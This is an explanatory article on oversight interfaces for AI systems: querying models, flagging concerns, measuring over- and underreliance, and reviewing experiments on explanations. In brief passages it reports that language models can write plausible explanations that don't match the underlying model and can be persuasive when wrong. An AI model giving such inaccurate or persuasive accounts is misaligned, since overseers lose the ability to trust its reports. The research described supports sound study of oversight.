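# Interfaces for Questioning AI Systems, Flagging Concerns and Adding Missing Context

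## What the interfaces are and how their effect on judgement is measured

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having a person judge what an AI system produces and change what happens next where necessary. The person, here called the overseer, may be a loan officer reviewing a credit recommendation, a radiologist checking a system's finding on a scan, or a programmer supervising an agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps). The law requires such a person for some high-risk uses. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives the European AI Act as the example. The overseer works through an interface, which determines what she can do about an output she doubts.

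Most experiments have used a very simple interface. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the field in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* and described the usual set-up, in which the system offers a prediction or recommendation and the person follows or ignores it. An approve-or-reject interface lets the person only accept or refuse the output, and the permission prompts of many agents have the same form. Other interfaces also let the overseer question the system, supply a fact, answer a question from the system or report a concern to someone else.

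### One loan application, two interfaces

In a hypothetical case, a bank's system recommends declining a loan application, and the loan officer has two buttons, one to accept the recommendation and one to refuse it. The file shows that the applicant's income fell by half last year. The officer remembers from a phone call that the applicant spent that year on parental leave and has since returned to her old salary. The buttons give the officer no way to find out whether the fall in income drove the recommendation, or to enter what she knows about the leave. If she refuses the recommendation, this applicant gets the loan, but the refusal doesn't record why, so the model will have the same fault when it assesses the next applicant back from leave.

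A fuller interface gives the officer a way to respond to each of these problems. She can ask the system which entries weighed most and what it would recommend if last year's income had stayed level. If the recommendation changes, the income entry decided the case. She can then add the missing fact and have the system recalculate its recommendation, or weigh the fact herself. She can also raise a flag, which records her concern and sends it to someone who can act on it, in this case the team that maintains the model. That team may find that the model treats every period of leave as a loss of earnings.

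Queries are meant to explain the system's reasons to the officer, added context to give the system information it lacks, and flags to report faults that nobody else would hear about. But the answer to a query may be convincing and wrong, and a flag may go unread. The "missing" fact may already be in the file, in which case the officer counts it twice. Only a test can establish whether she has information that the system lacks.

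### WHY and HOW

People have wanted to question AI systems for about fifty years. MYCIN, an expert system (a program that reasons with hand-written rules) built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. It asked the physician questions about the patient, each prompted by a rule it was trying to apply. MYCIN's builders recount in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that Edward Shortliffe first added a debugging command called RULE, which printed the current rule in LISP, the project's programming language. At weekly meetings, the team noticed that the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician, so they wrote a translator.

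Randall Davis then developed the RULE command into WHY. A physician who typed WHY saw the rule behind the current question, and each further WHY moved one step up the chain of reasoning until it reached the program's main goal. HOW moved down the branches. After receiving the advice, the physician could also type free-text questions, which the program handled largely by keyword search.

MYCIN's builders took some of their reasons for having the program explain itself from a 1973 essay by Gorry, who worked on a kidney-disease program at M.I.T. Gorry wanted an expert to be able to see and correct the steps and facts of a deduction, which is close to what an overseer needs. The builders later listed five reasons for explanation: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Acceptance and persuasion fit oversight badly, because a persuasive explanation does harm when the conclusion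 is wrong. The explanation facility also kept no track of the conversation, so each question had to be complete in itself, and the team found simple questions that could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew.

In MYCIN, the program directed the consultation and the physician could interrupt. Mixed-initiative interfaces are more equal because either side can start an exchange. The person can question or correct the program, and the program can prompt the person for a missing fact before answering.

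### Overreliance, underreliance and accuracy

Whether any of this improves judgement depends on how often the overseer ends up with the right decision. In a task with two options, such as lend or decline, to refuse one answer is to choose the other, and three numbers fix the result. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. Let *o* be overreliance, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts, and *u* underreliance, the share of right outputs that she refuses. She decides correctly when she accepts a right output or refuses a wrong one, so:

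final accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis on the same sum and calls its two parts correct adherence and correct overrides. If *a* = 0.8, *o* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.075, the overseer's decisions in 1,000 loan cases are distributed as follows.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer refuses |
|---|---|---|
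| 800 right outputs | 740 (correct) | 60 (wrong) |
| 200 wrong outputs | 120 (wrong) | 80 (correct) |

That makes 820 correct decisions, an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for the system alone. The officer misses more than half of the system's errors but still improves accuracy slightly, because 80 of her 140 refusals correct an error and the other 60 replace a right answer with a wrong one.

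Refusals do more harm than good when *au* exceeds (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*), which in this example happens when *u* is above 0.1. An officer with *u* = 0.15 would overturn 120 right answers and correct 80 wrong ones, for a final accuracy of 0.76. The bank would do better to follow the system without her.

A more accurate system is harder for her to improve on. If *a* rises to 0.95 while *o* and *u* keep their first values, she catches 20 errors in 1,000 cases but changes about 71 right answers to wrong ones. Her final accuracy is then near 0.90, five points below the system's. At these rates, she makes the results worse whenever the system's accuracy is above about 0.84. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because in practice the rates would probably shift as well. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work in which people quickly over-rely on highly reliable automation and under-rely on unreliable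 automation.

Final accuracy alone can also mislead because it can rise without any improvement in judgement. With the 0.8 system, an overseer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones and accepts 70% of both reaches an accuracy of 0.62. If something in the interface makes her accept 90% of both, she reaches 0.74, though she is no better at spotting errors. Schoeffer et al. make the general point in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that blind adherence raises expected accuracy. A feature that only makes people more compliant will therefore look like a success with any system that is right more often than not, unless the experiment reports *o* and *u* separately.

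With more than two options, the formula no longer holds. Suppose the system names one of five possible diagnoses for a scan. A radiologist who rightly rejects that diagnosis must still choose among the other four. The second term therefore needs another factor, *c*, the chance that her replacement answer is right, and becomes (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)*c*. With the first set of numbers and a blind guess among the remaining four (*c* = 0.25), her accuracy is 0.76. She needs *c* = 0.75 to match the system. Reports, programs and plans have no short list of alternatives. Rejecting a bad one may matter a great deal, but someone still has to find a good one.

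### Who changed whose mind

The rate *o* has a blind spot. When the officer accepts a wrong recommendation, the system may have talked her out of a right view, or she may have made the same mistake unaided. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two by asking for one decision before the advice and another after it. They count only cases in which person and system first disagreed and one of them was right, and they compute two ratios:

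- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the system right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases in which the person was first right and the system wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

They leave out cases of agreement because a person who held the same view throughout gives no sign of whom she relied on.

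Suppose that the officer, deciding alone, gets 760 of the 1,000 loans right, 640 where the system is also right and 120 where it is wrong. After seeing the system's advice, she switches to the right answer in 100 of the 160 cases where only the system was right, so RAIR is 62.5%. She keeps her right answer in 80 of the 120 cases where only she was right, so RSR is about 67%. If she never changes her mind when the system agrees with her, the totals match the table above.

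The system therefore misled her in only 40 of the 120 cases where she accepted a wrong output. The word "overreliance" can cover either count, so two experiments could report different rates for identical behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines it as accepting incorrect advice, which gives 120 out of 200, or 60%. Schemmer and colleagues reserve it for people who were right to begin with, which gives 40 out of 120, or 33%.

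The officer also achieves complementarity, because she and the system together are more accurate (0.82) than either she (0.76) or the system (0.80) is alone. Schoeffer and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any gain over the system alone.

Schoeffer and colleagues point out two drawbacks of asking for a first decision: many workplaces show the recommendation from the start, and a person who has committed to an answer may cling to it. But the first decision also makes a useful benchmark possible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares a team's performance with the best result anyone could get by combining the person's own prediction with the recommendation. If the person's prediction adds hardly any information, no interface that uses only those two inputs could have produced much complementarity, so it would be unfair to blame the explanations.

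### What advice and explanations add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides a baseline across many tasks. It is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Effects are reported as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This loss was a little larger in tasks with a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27).

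Much depended on who was better to start with. Where people outperformed the system, the combination beat both (0.46); where the system outperformed people, it fell short of the system (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used one interface for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
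| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The suggested reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is consistent with the arithmetic of refusals, but it is still a hypothesis.

The average loss may not be constant. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it disappears when the 2024 analysis is limited to experiments from 2022 and 2023. But when the team behind the 2024 analysis repeated it for generative AI, they found a loss again. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and found a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of person and system. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments also tested the system by itself. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the team checked 30 papers at each stage,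 so the exact values deserve some caution.

Static explanations appear beside the output, and the overseer can't question or change them. For years they were the preferred remedy. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That finding is exploratory, and it concerns the easier comparison, because a person who simply follows a strong system more often will also do better than a person working alone.

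Schemmer and colleagues had 200 participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. For half the participants, the interface highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI system. RAIR was higher with highlighting (38.9%, compared with 29.6% without it), at the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05), while RSR changed little (69.5%, compared with 71.9%). Final accuracy was 56.3% with highlighting and 53.9% without it, which was not a significant difference, and neither group achieved complementarity. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that the system was wrong on half of them, a much higher error rate than most people will encounter.

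Other explanations have moved the two ratios in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants given explanations that included examples took more good advice (a higher RAIR) than those given explanations by features alone, but gave up more of their own right answers (a lower RSR) than those given no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). The experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour and found similarly mixed results for interventions, including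 explanations: seven positive, five negative and six with no explicit effect. Twenty of the studies used novices.

A serious objection to treating these results as a verdict on explanations is that the typical participant had little chance to learn when an explanation signals an error. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical participant did about 30 trials in one session, with no practice, and never learned which answers had been correct. When participants got explanations but no outcome feedback, people working with the system did clearly worse than the better of the person or the system alone (*g* = −0.31). With feedback the estimate was positive (0.3), but it rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to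 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the comparison is only a correlation.

At least one experiment that combined explanations with feedback found no benefit from the explanations. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 people to predict either a person's income bracket or whether a defendant would reoffend, and told them after every trial whether they had been right. Seeing the system's prediction improved accuracy on the income task but made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Adding an explanation made no significant difference on either task. Ten of the 100 participants who saw only predictions were more accurate than the system, as were four of the 100 who also saw explanations. This result suggests that feedback is not enough to make explanations work, though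 it may well be necessary.

### Trust, satisfaction and understanding

Many evaluations of interfaces ask people how they felt about the system, but favourable answers are weak evidence of accuracy. Trust is an attitude, and it can stay the same while reliance, which is behaviour, changes. In the hotel-review experiment, RAIR rose by nine points with explanations while average trust barely changed (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI did follow its advice more often (*r* = 0.425), but self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. How often people follow advice also measures only agreement, and whether agreeing is right depends on the advice.

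Understanding is a better candidate, since an overseer who can predict a system's behaviour might also predict its mistakes, but predicting an output is a different skill from judging whether it is true. One kind of explanation, the "anchor", is a short if-then rule sufficient to produce the system's prediction in a given case. In earlier experiments, anchors helped people predict a model's output faster and more accurately, and people strongly preferred them. When Alufaisan and colleagues gave people anchors for decisions about income and reoffending, the decisions did not improve.

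Satisfaction may still matter indirectly, because oversight is tedious and bored overseers stop checking. In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They asked for insight into how the system reached its grades, a way to contribute meaningfully, and ways to exchange ideas with colleagues and the AI, which an interface with only two buttons can't provide. They then designed interfaces as paper mock-ups, so the workshops are good evidence of what overseers want but don't yet show how many grading errors such an interface would help them catch.

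## Questioning a predictive model about its output

A predictive model turns a row of entries, such as an applicant's income and debts, into a category or a score. It gives no reasons for the result, so when an overseer asks for them, a separate method has to work them out, usually by changing the entries and seeing how the output changes. Different questions need different methods. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) paired the common questions about a loan recommendation with five methods from explainable AI (XAI), roughly as follows.

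| Question | Example | Method | How it produces an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why? | Which entries weighed most in this case? | Feature attribution | Divides the gap between this prediction and a typical one among the entries |
| Why not the other answer, and what would change it? | What is the smallest change that would get the loan approved? | Counterfactual search | Looks for the nearest edited profile that gets the other answer |
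| What if? | What if last year's income had been higher? | Re-running an edited case | Puts the edited profile through the model |
| How in general? | How does income affect the prediction across applicants? | Partial dependence | Gives every applicant in a data set the same income, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other incomes |
| By what steps? | Which tests led to this answer? | Decision path | Lists the yes-or-no tests that the case went through in a decision tree |

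Re-running an edited case gives the model's own output, as does a counterfactual search that finds a profile reversing the decision. The other methods simplify the model's behavior. Partial dependence is an average, so it can hide that income matters a great deal for applicants with large debts and hardly at all for the rest. A decision path is exact only if the model is a single tree. For a more complicated model, the path comes from a tree trained to imitate it, and the imitation may be poor. Attribution methods can also disagree. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one case and uses that model's weights as the explanation, while SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

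### Three questions about one declined loan

Suppose that the model in the loan officer's case is a simple formula, which approves any application that scores 65 or more:

score = 100 − 100 × (debt ÷ income)

The applicant has debts of €12,000. Her income was €40,000 before her parental leave and €20,000 last year, so her score is 40 and the model recommends declining.

The officer first asks why. SHAP compares the applicant with a typical one, who here has an income of €40,000, debts of €4,000 and a score of 90. It then divides the 50-point gap between income and debt. If the typical applicant's income is reduced first, the score falls by 10 points, and increasing the debt then lowers it by another 40. If the debt is increased first, the score falls by 20 points, and reducing the income then lowers it by another 30. Averaging over the two orders gives −20 for income and −30 for debt, so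 debt comes top of the list. In practice, SHAP uses many comparison applicants and many more entries, but the principle is the same.

Next, she asks what the model would recommend if last year's income had stayed at €40,000. The edited case scores 70, which is an approval. The fall in income was enough to decide the case, even though it came second in the attribution. She couldn't have worked this out from the attribution, because adding back income's 20 points gives only 60. A Shapley value averages an entry's effect over different starting points, but she asked about one change from one starting point.

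Finally, she asks for the smallest change that would reverse the recommendation. Measured in euros, it is a €5,000 reduction in debt, since income would have to rise by about €14,300 to have the same effect. This is useful advice for an applicant, but less useful to an officer who suspects that the income figure is misleading. A search that returns only the smallest change would leave out income.

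The what-if question was the most useful to her, but she knew to ask it only because she remembered the phone call. All three answers describe the model and are not evidence about whether this applicant will repay, so the officer still has to judge that.

### Turning a typed question into a calculation

Few loan officers would know which of these methods to run. TalkToModel, an early system that let people simply type the question, used a language model to choose the method. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe how it translates each question into a short command in a small programming language. In their notation, the officer's what-if question about applicant 89 would become something like this:

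`predict(change(filter(data, id, 89), income, 40000, set))`

The command finds the applicant, sets her income to 40,000 and runs the predictive model again. The program then puts the result into a prepared sentence. The language model can't invent an answer because it only translates the question.

To train the translator, Slack and colleagues wrote 687 template questions with matching commands and had a program fill the blanks with the column names and values of a particular data set, which typically gave 20,000 to 40,000 training pairs. As the language model writes a command, the system blocks any word that would break the grammar, so every command can run. For "why" questions, the system tries several attribution methods, adds random noise to the entries each one ranks highest, and keeps the method whose top entries change the prediction most. The grammar could express 30 of the 31 core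 questions that Liao and colleagues had compiled from interviews with designers of AI products.

A system may have a command for a question but fail to recognise the question in a user's wording. When crowdworkers reworded questions about a German credit data set, the best translator produced exactly the right command for 63.5% of them. Its accuracy was 74.6% when the command had a structure seen in training and 44.6% when it didn't. Because the grammar allows only commands that can run, a misread question can easily produce a correct answer to a different question. TalkToModel's replies restate the group of people and the change they refer to, so an attentive user has a chance to notice the error.

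Slack and colleagues then compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard. Forty-five healthcare workers, nearly all new to machine learning, answered ten multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes, five with each interface. With TalkToModel, they answered 86% of the questions and got 92% of those right. With the dashboard, they answered 75% and got 66% of those right. If a skipped question counts as wrong, that is about 79% against 49%. The median time per question with TalkToModel was also about half as long. TalkToModel made participants much better at finding things out about the model. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age in the prediction for one patient, and participants never had to decide whether a patient had diabetes.

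Later designs give the language model a larger role. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values into prose for relationship managers and call-centre staff, which risks producing plausible explanations that don't match the underlying model. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) includes a sample conversation in which this could happen. A declined applicant asks how a higher income would affect the result. The system uses the SHAP value to estimate that an income of around $50,000 might bring the income contribution close to zero, then offers to run the model with the new figure. As the loan example shows, such an estimate can get the decision wrong when re-running the model would have given the answer. A later section covers the separate problem of whether a language model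 describes its own reasoning truthfully.

### Judging loans with a dashboard or a chat assistant

He and colleagues tested whether such queries help people judge the cases themselves. They recruited 306 people online, more than three-quarters of whom had no background in machine learning. Each participant judged ten loan applications, first alone and then again after seeing a model's recommendation. The researchers picked the cases so that the model was right about seven of the ten, after 20 people in a pilot without AI had got about 60% right.

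All five groups saw the recommendation, and they differed in what else they could use:

- The control group had no explanations.
- The dashboard group could open any of the five methods in the table above from a menu.
- The guided chat group reached the same methods through a scripted assistant with buttons and menus.
- The tailored chat group used the same assistant, but it steered them towards the three entries that they had named as the reasons for their first decision.
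- The language-model group typed questions freely to an assistant built on GPT-4, which called the methods and wrote up the results.

In the table below, RAIR again measures how often people switched to correct advice, and RSR measures how often they kept a correct answer. The last two columns are not in the original results but can be calculated from them, because with two options, a group's accuracy and its rate of agreement with the model together determine how many correct and incorrect recommendations it accepted.

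| Group | Minutes | Accuracy | RAIR | RSR | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 22 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 70% | 24% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 85% | 14% |
| Guided chat | 52 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 87% | 10% |
| Tailored chat | 45 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 85% | 15% |
| Language model | 62 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 93% | 13% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant (*p* = 0.059, against a threshold of 0.0125 corrected for testing four hypotheses). No group matched the model's 70% accuracy, which participants could have reached by accepting every recommendation.

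Accuracy stayed nearly level because people with the language-model assistant accepted more of the right recommendations but also more of the wrong ones, and the two effects offset each other. The average person in the control group accepted 5.3 of the seven right recommendations and 2.1 of the three wrong ones. With the assistant, these figures rose to 6.1 and 2.8. For a bank that employs loan officers to catch the model's errors, this result is worse than it looks from the accuracy column. People also took almost three times as long with the assistant.

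The fall in RSR is the best-supported finding. It was significant for all four groups with explanations, and the language-model group also had a significantly lower RSR than the dashboard group. The evidence for an improvement in RAIR is weaker. Only the guided chat group differed significantly from the control group, and the overall test (*p* = 0.026) would not meet the researchers' significance threshold.

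Some features of the design limit how far the results generalize. The preregistration did not cover the language-model group, which was a follow-up. Only three of the ten recommendations were wrong, so each participant's RSR is based on at most three decisions. Participants in the chat groups had to view at least two kinds of explanation for every case, which accounts for part of the extra time. An overseer who asks questions only when something looks odd may benefit more from the chat.

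He and colleagues found no significant difference in ratings of understanding between the dashboard and the two scripted chats. They report no support for their hypothesis, yet they write in their abstract that the chat interface brought a better understanding of the system than the dashboard. They did find a significant difference on a second, "objective" measure of understanding, because the language-model group scored worse than the other three groups with explanations.

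The second measure compared the three entries that participants said had most influenced their own decision with the model's SHAP ranking. Someone who understood the model perfectly but thought it gave too much weight to income would get a low score. The measure therefore reflects agreement with the model's priorities more than understanding, and a bank doesn't need agreement from a person who checks the model.

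### Correcting a model with known faults

The loan participants had no particular reason to expect errors and never learned which recommendations had been wrong. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues changed both conditions in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026). Their 42 participants predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the calendar, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately weakened by training it on only part of the data. A layperson could spot its faults, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. The researchers told participants that the model was imperfect.

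All participants saw the model's predictions and plots of how each entry contributed to them. They first practiced on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true number of rentals after each attempt. During practice, one group could ask a language-model assistant questions, and the other could consult a fixed set of written questions and answers. Both groups then predicted new cases without assistance or feedback.

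Participants' predictions were off by 99.3 rentals on average, compared with 120.6 for the model. The average error did not differ significantly between the chat group (100.7) and the group with written answers (97.9). The groups also did not differ significantly on tests of how well they understood the model (50% and 47% correct) and could identify its weak spots (34% and 31%).

Every participant in the experiment had assistance, so the gain can't be credited to the chat or the written answers. It could instead have come from the plots, the feedback or common sense about cycling in the wind. Kruschel and colleagues present the results as preliminary and plan a full study that adds an unassisted group and varies the plots and the feedback separately.

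They also doubt that a much larger sample would change the comparison between the two forms of assistance, but 42 people are too few to tell. The 95% interval implied by their test statistic runs from the chat group being about 10 rentals more accurate to about 15 less accurate. The gain over the model was only 21, so either form of assistance could still be better by enough to matter.

The comparison with the loan experiment is still useful. People corrected a model successfully when they knew the subject, expected errors and had practised with the right answers. Berger and colleagues had suggested that most experiments on explanations lacked this kind of practice, though the bike-rental study doesn't isolate its effect.

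### Redirecting a model's attention

Overseers can also probe an image classifier by changing which parts of a picture it uses. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always ...* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface for doing this with a model that identifies birds. The model divides a photo into a grid of 49 patches and compares them with patches in similar training photos. A user who thinks the model missed something can select other patches and see whether the answer changes. In one example, the model misidentifies a cardinal as a summer tanager when it uses only patches of the body, but identifies it correctly when the user adds the beak.

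Eighteen people with machine-learning expertise made 1,400 decisions to accept or reject the model's original answer, which was right for half of the photos. Those who could redirect the model did so about twice per photo. Their accuracy was 73.6%, not significantly different from the 72.7% for those who saw only a static explanation. Overreliance was almost identical, at 41% and 40% respectively.

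The results look different once they are split by what the model did after the edit:

| Original answer | After the user's edits | Participants decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.8% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong answer | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong answer | 62.1% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right answer | 65.4% |

Participants seem to have taken an unchanged answer as a sign that it was correct. This helped them when the model was right but hurt them when it was wrong, and in those cases they did little better than chance. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a steady answer raised participants' confidence, but they didn't measure it. The wrong answers that stayed the same after an edit may also have been harder to spot in the first place.

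If people did conclude that an answer is right when it stays the same after an edit, that inference is weaker than it feels, because wrong answers often stay the same too. Suppose that right answers stay the same after 80% of edits and wrong answers after 60%. With equal numbers of each, an answer that stays the same is right only 57% of the time. The same caution applies to a loan officer who changes an entry or two and gets the same recommendation.

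Nguyen and colleagues think their task may have left little for users to fix, since most of the birds were already centred and clearly visible. Cluttered scenes might show a benefit.

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) gave physicians material for checking an AI's diagnosis, but no control over the model. The 69 physicians diagnosed chest X-rays, some with the AI's diagnosis alone and some with four confirmed examples of that diagnosis beside it. When the AI was right, physicians were right 69% of the time with the examples and 64% without them. When the AI was wrong, they were right 27% of the time either way. Solomon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% with examples, but this figure matches only the cases where the AI was right. Across all cases in the experiment, accuracy with examples would be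 about 55%.

They also conclude that physicians trust AI too much, but these numbers don't establish that. Without AI, physicians got only 24% right on the X-rays that the AI misread, so those images were probably difficult. The experiment does suggest that the examples gave little help in finding the right diagnosis when the AI had missed it. However, the intervals extend around 15 points on either side, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

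### Is an illusion of understanding to blame?

He and colleagues attribute the overreliance in their loan experiment to the illusion of explanatory depth, a term from Rozenblit and Keil (2002). As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes it, people feel they know how a bicycle or a zip works, but their confidence collapses when someone asks for a detailed explanation. On this account, the loan participants thought they understood how the model worked and so stopped looking for its mistakes. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) applies the idea to AI and warns that more explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving understanding or performance.

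*Irresponsible Counselors* describes some direct evidence that the illusion occurs with AI. In an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, people felt they understood a model after seeing explanations, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. It is harder to tell whether the illusion caused the overreliance in the loan experiment.

To show an illusion of understanding, researchers have to compare how well people think they understand something with how well they actually do. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), which deals with explainer videos, states that the illusion exists only where the two differ and can be assessed only after the explanation. He et al. collected ratings of understanding afterwards, but they never asked participants to predict the model's output or explain how it worked. They inferred the illusion from the overreliance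 that it was supposed to explain.

Their other data fit the account only loosely. If chat creates a stronger illusion than a dashboard, chat users should have rated their understanding higher, but their ratings weren't significantly higher. The language-model group relied on the model most uncritically, yet it reported slightly less trust than the other groups with explanations, though not significantly. People who rated their understanding of the entries higher did tend to have a lower RSR (a correlation of −0.29), but the correlation for the "objective" measure was nearly the same (−0.30). If false understanding were the cause, real understanding should protect people, or at least do less harm. But the "objective" measure partly reflects agreement with the model, so this comparison can't show whether false understanding is the cause.

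Explanations don't always inflate people's sense of understanding. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding the same before and after seeing explanations, but said in conversation that it had improved. They had learned from the explanations how much there was to know, so they rated themselves against a higher standard. The paper also cites an earlier study in which detailed explanations raised people's measured understanding but lowered their own ratings of it.

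Conversation can also produce real understanding. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) asked 120 people which of three image classifiers would be most accurate on new images. The classifiers had given identical answers for different reasons, so participants could choose only by using explanations of those answers. Half of them then discussed the explanations with a human expert whom they believed to be an AI system. Their choices improved, while those of people who spent 15 minutes reading about the explanations did not. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 60 people, replaced the expert with a model trained for the purpose and again found an improvement over reading alone. Participants in both studies were learning to read explanations and choose between models. The loan participants had to decide whether one particular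 output was wrong, which is much harder to learn from an explanation of how the model produced it.

A direct test of the illusion would ask people to rate their understanding of the model and then predict its output in new cases. It would then check whether those who overestimate their understanding the most also accept the most wrong advice. Half of the participants could also write out how the model works before they decide whether to accept its advice. If the illusion causes people to accept wrong advice, this exercise should lower their ratings and help them catch more errors.

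A simpler explanation is that any account of why the model recommended something is also an argument for the recommendation, and people find arguments persuasive whether or not they feel they understand the model. In line with this, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model increased reliance on a model's predictions but did not meaningfully improve average accuracy. Fewer participants outperformed the model when given persuasive explanations than when given neutral explanations or predictions alone.

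Persuasive explanations do less harm when people can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested explanations on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with a model that was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw explanations from a language model got 72.5% of the questions right, against 48.5% for those who saw only the predictions. They accepted 89.2% of the model's right answers and answered correctly 47.5% of the time when it was wrong, the best of any group on both measures. They also gave the highest ratings for understanding and trust, and here the ratings matched their results. The results probably differ from those of the loan experiment because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the text. A loan file doesn't show whether the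 applicant will repay, and a SHAP value offers no way to check.

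## Discussing a disagreement with the system before deciding

Some interfaces start from the overseer's own view, which an explanation of the model's recommendation leaves no place for. A loan officer, for example, records her decision on an applicant, and sometimes her reasons, before she sees the system's output. The system then compares her decision with its own output, lists evidence for and against her answer, asks her a question about it, or argues for the other side.

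### Answering before the system does

People who see a recommendation first tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Designers try to prevent this with cognitive forcing, in which the interface asks people for their own decision before showing the system's, or makes them wait for the output. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments by Buçinca and others in which these measures reduced reliance on AI. The paper also notes that people may reject more correct recommendations, and that the interface still doesn't help them resolve a disagreement once they see one.

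Answering before seeing the system's recommendation does not prevent overreliance either. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, all five groups answered first and still accepted most of the wrong recommendations. Much therefore depends on what the interface offers between the first answer and the final one.

### Evidence for and against a hypothesis

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes dropping the recommendation altogether, an approach he calls evaluative AI. The person considers a hypothesis, and the system shows the evidence for and against that hypothesis and the alternatives. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool of this kind for images of skin lesions. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma can see which features of the image count for and against that diagnosis, then check the same for a harmless mole. Miller accepts that recommendations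 may still work best in some settings, such as decisions at scale.

The skin tool measures evidence with a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a finding *e*, the usual definition is:

weight of evidence = log [P(*e* if *h* is true) ÷ P(*e* if *h* is false)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of melanomas and 15% of other moles have an uneven border. The ratio is 4, and the weight is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so an uneven border has a weight of +2. If 20% of melanomas and 40% of other moles have an even colour, that finding has a weight of −1. If the two findings are independent within each group, a mole with both has a total weight of +1, so the odds of melanoma double.

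But if only one mole in 20 is a melanoma to begin with, doubling the odds takes them from 1:19 to 2:19, a probability of just under 10%. Melanoma is still unlikely, even though the evidence favours it. A dermatologist who reads only the lists of evidence for and against could easily miss this, because the lists leave out how common melanoma is.

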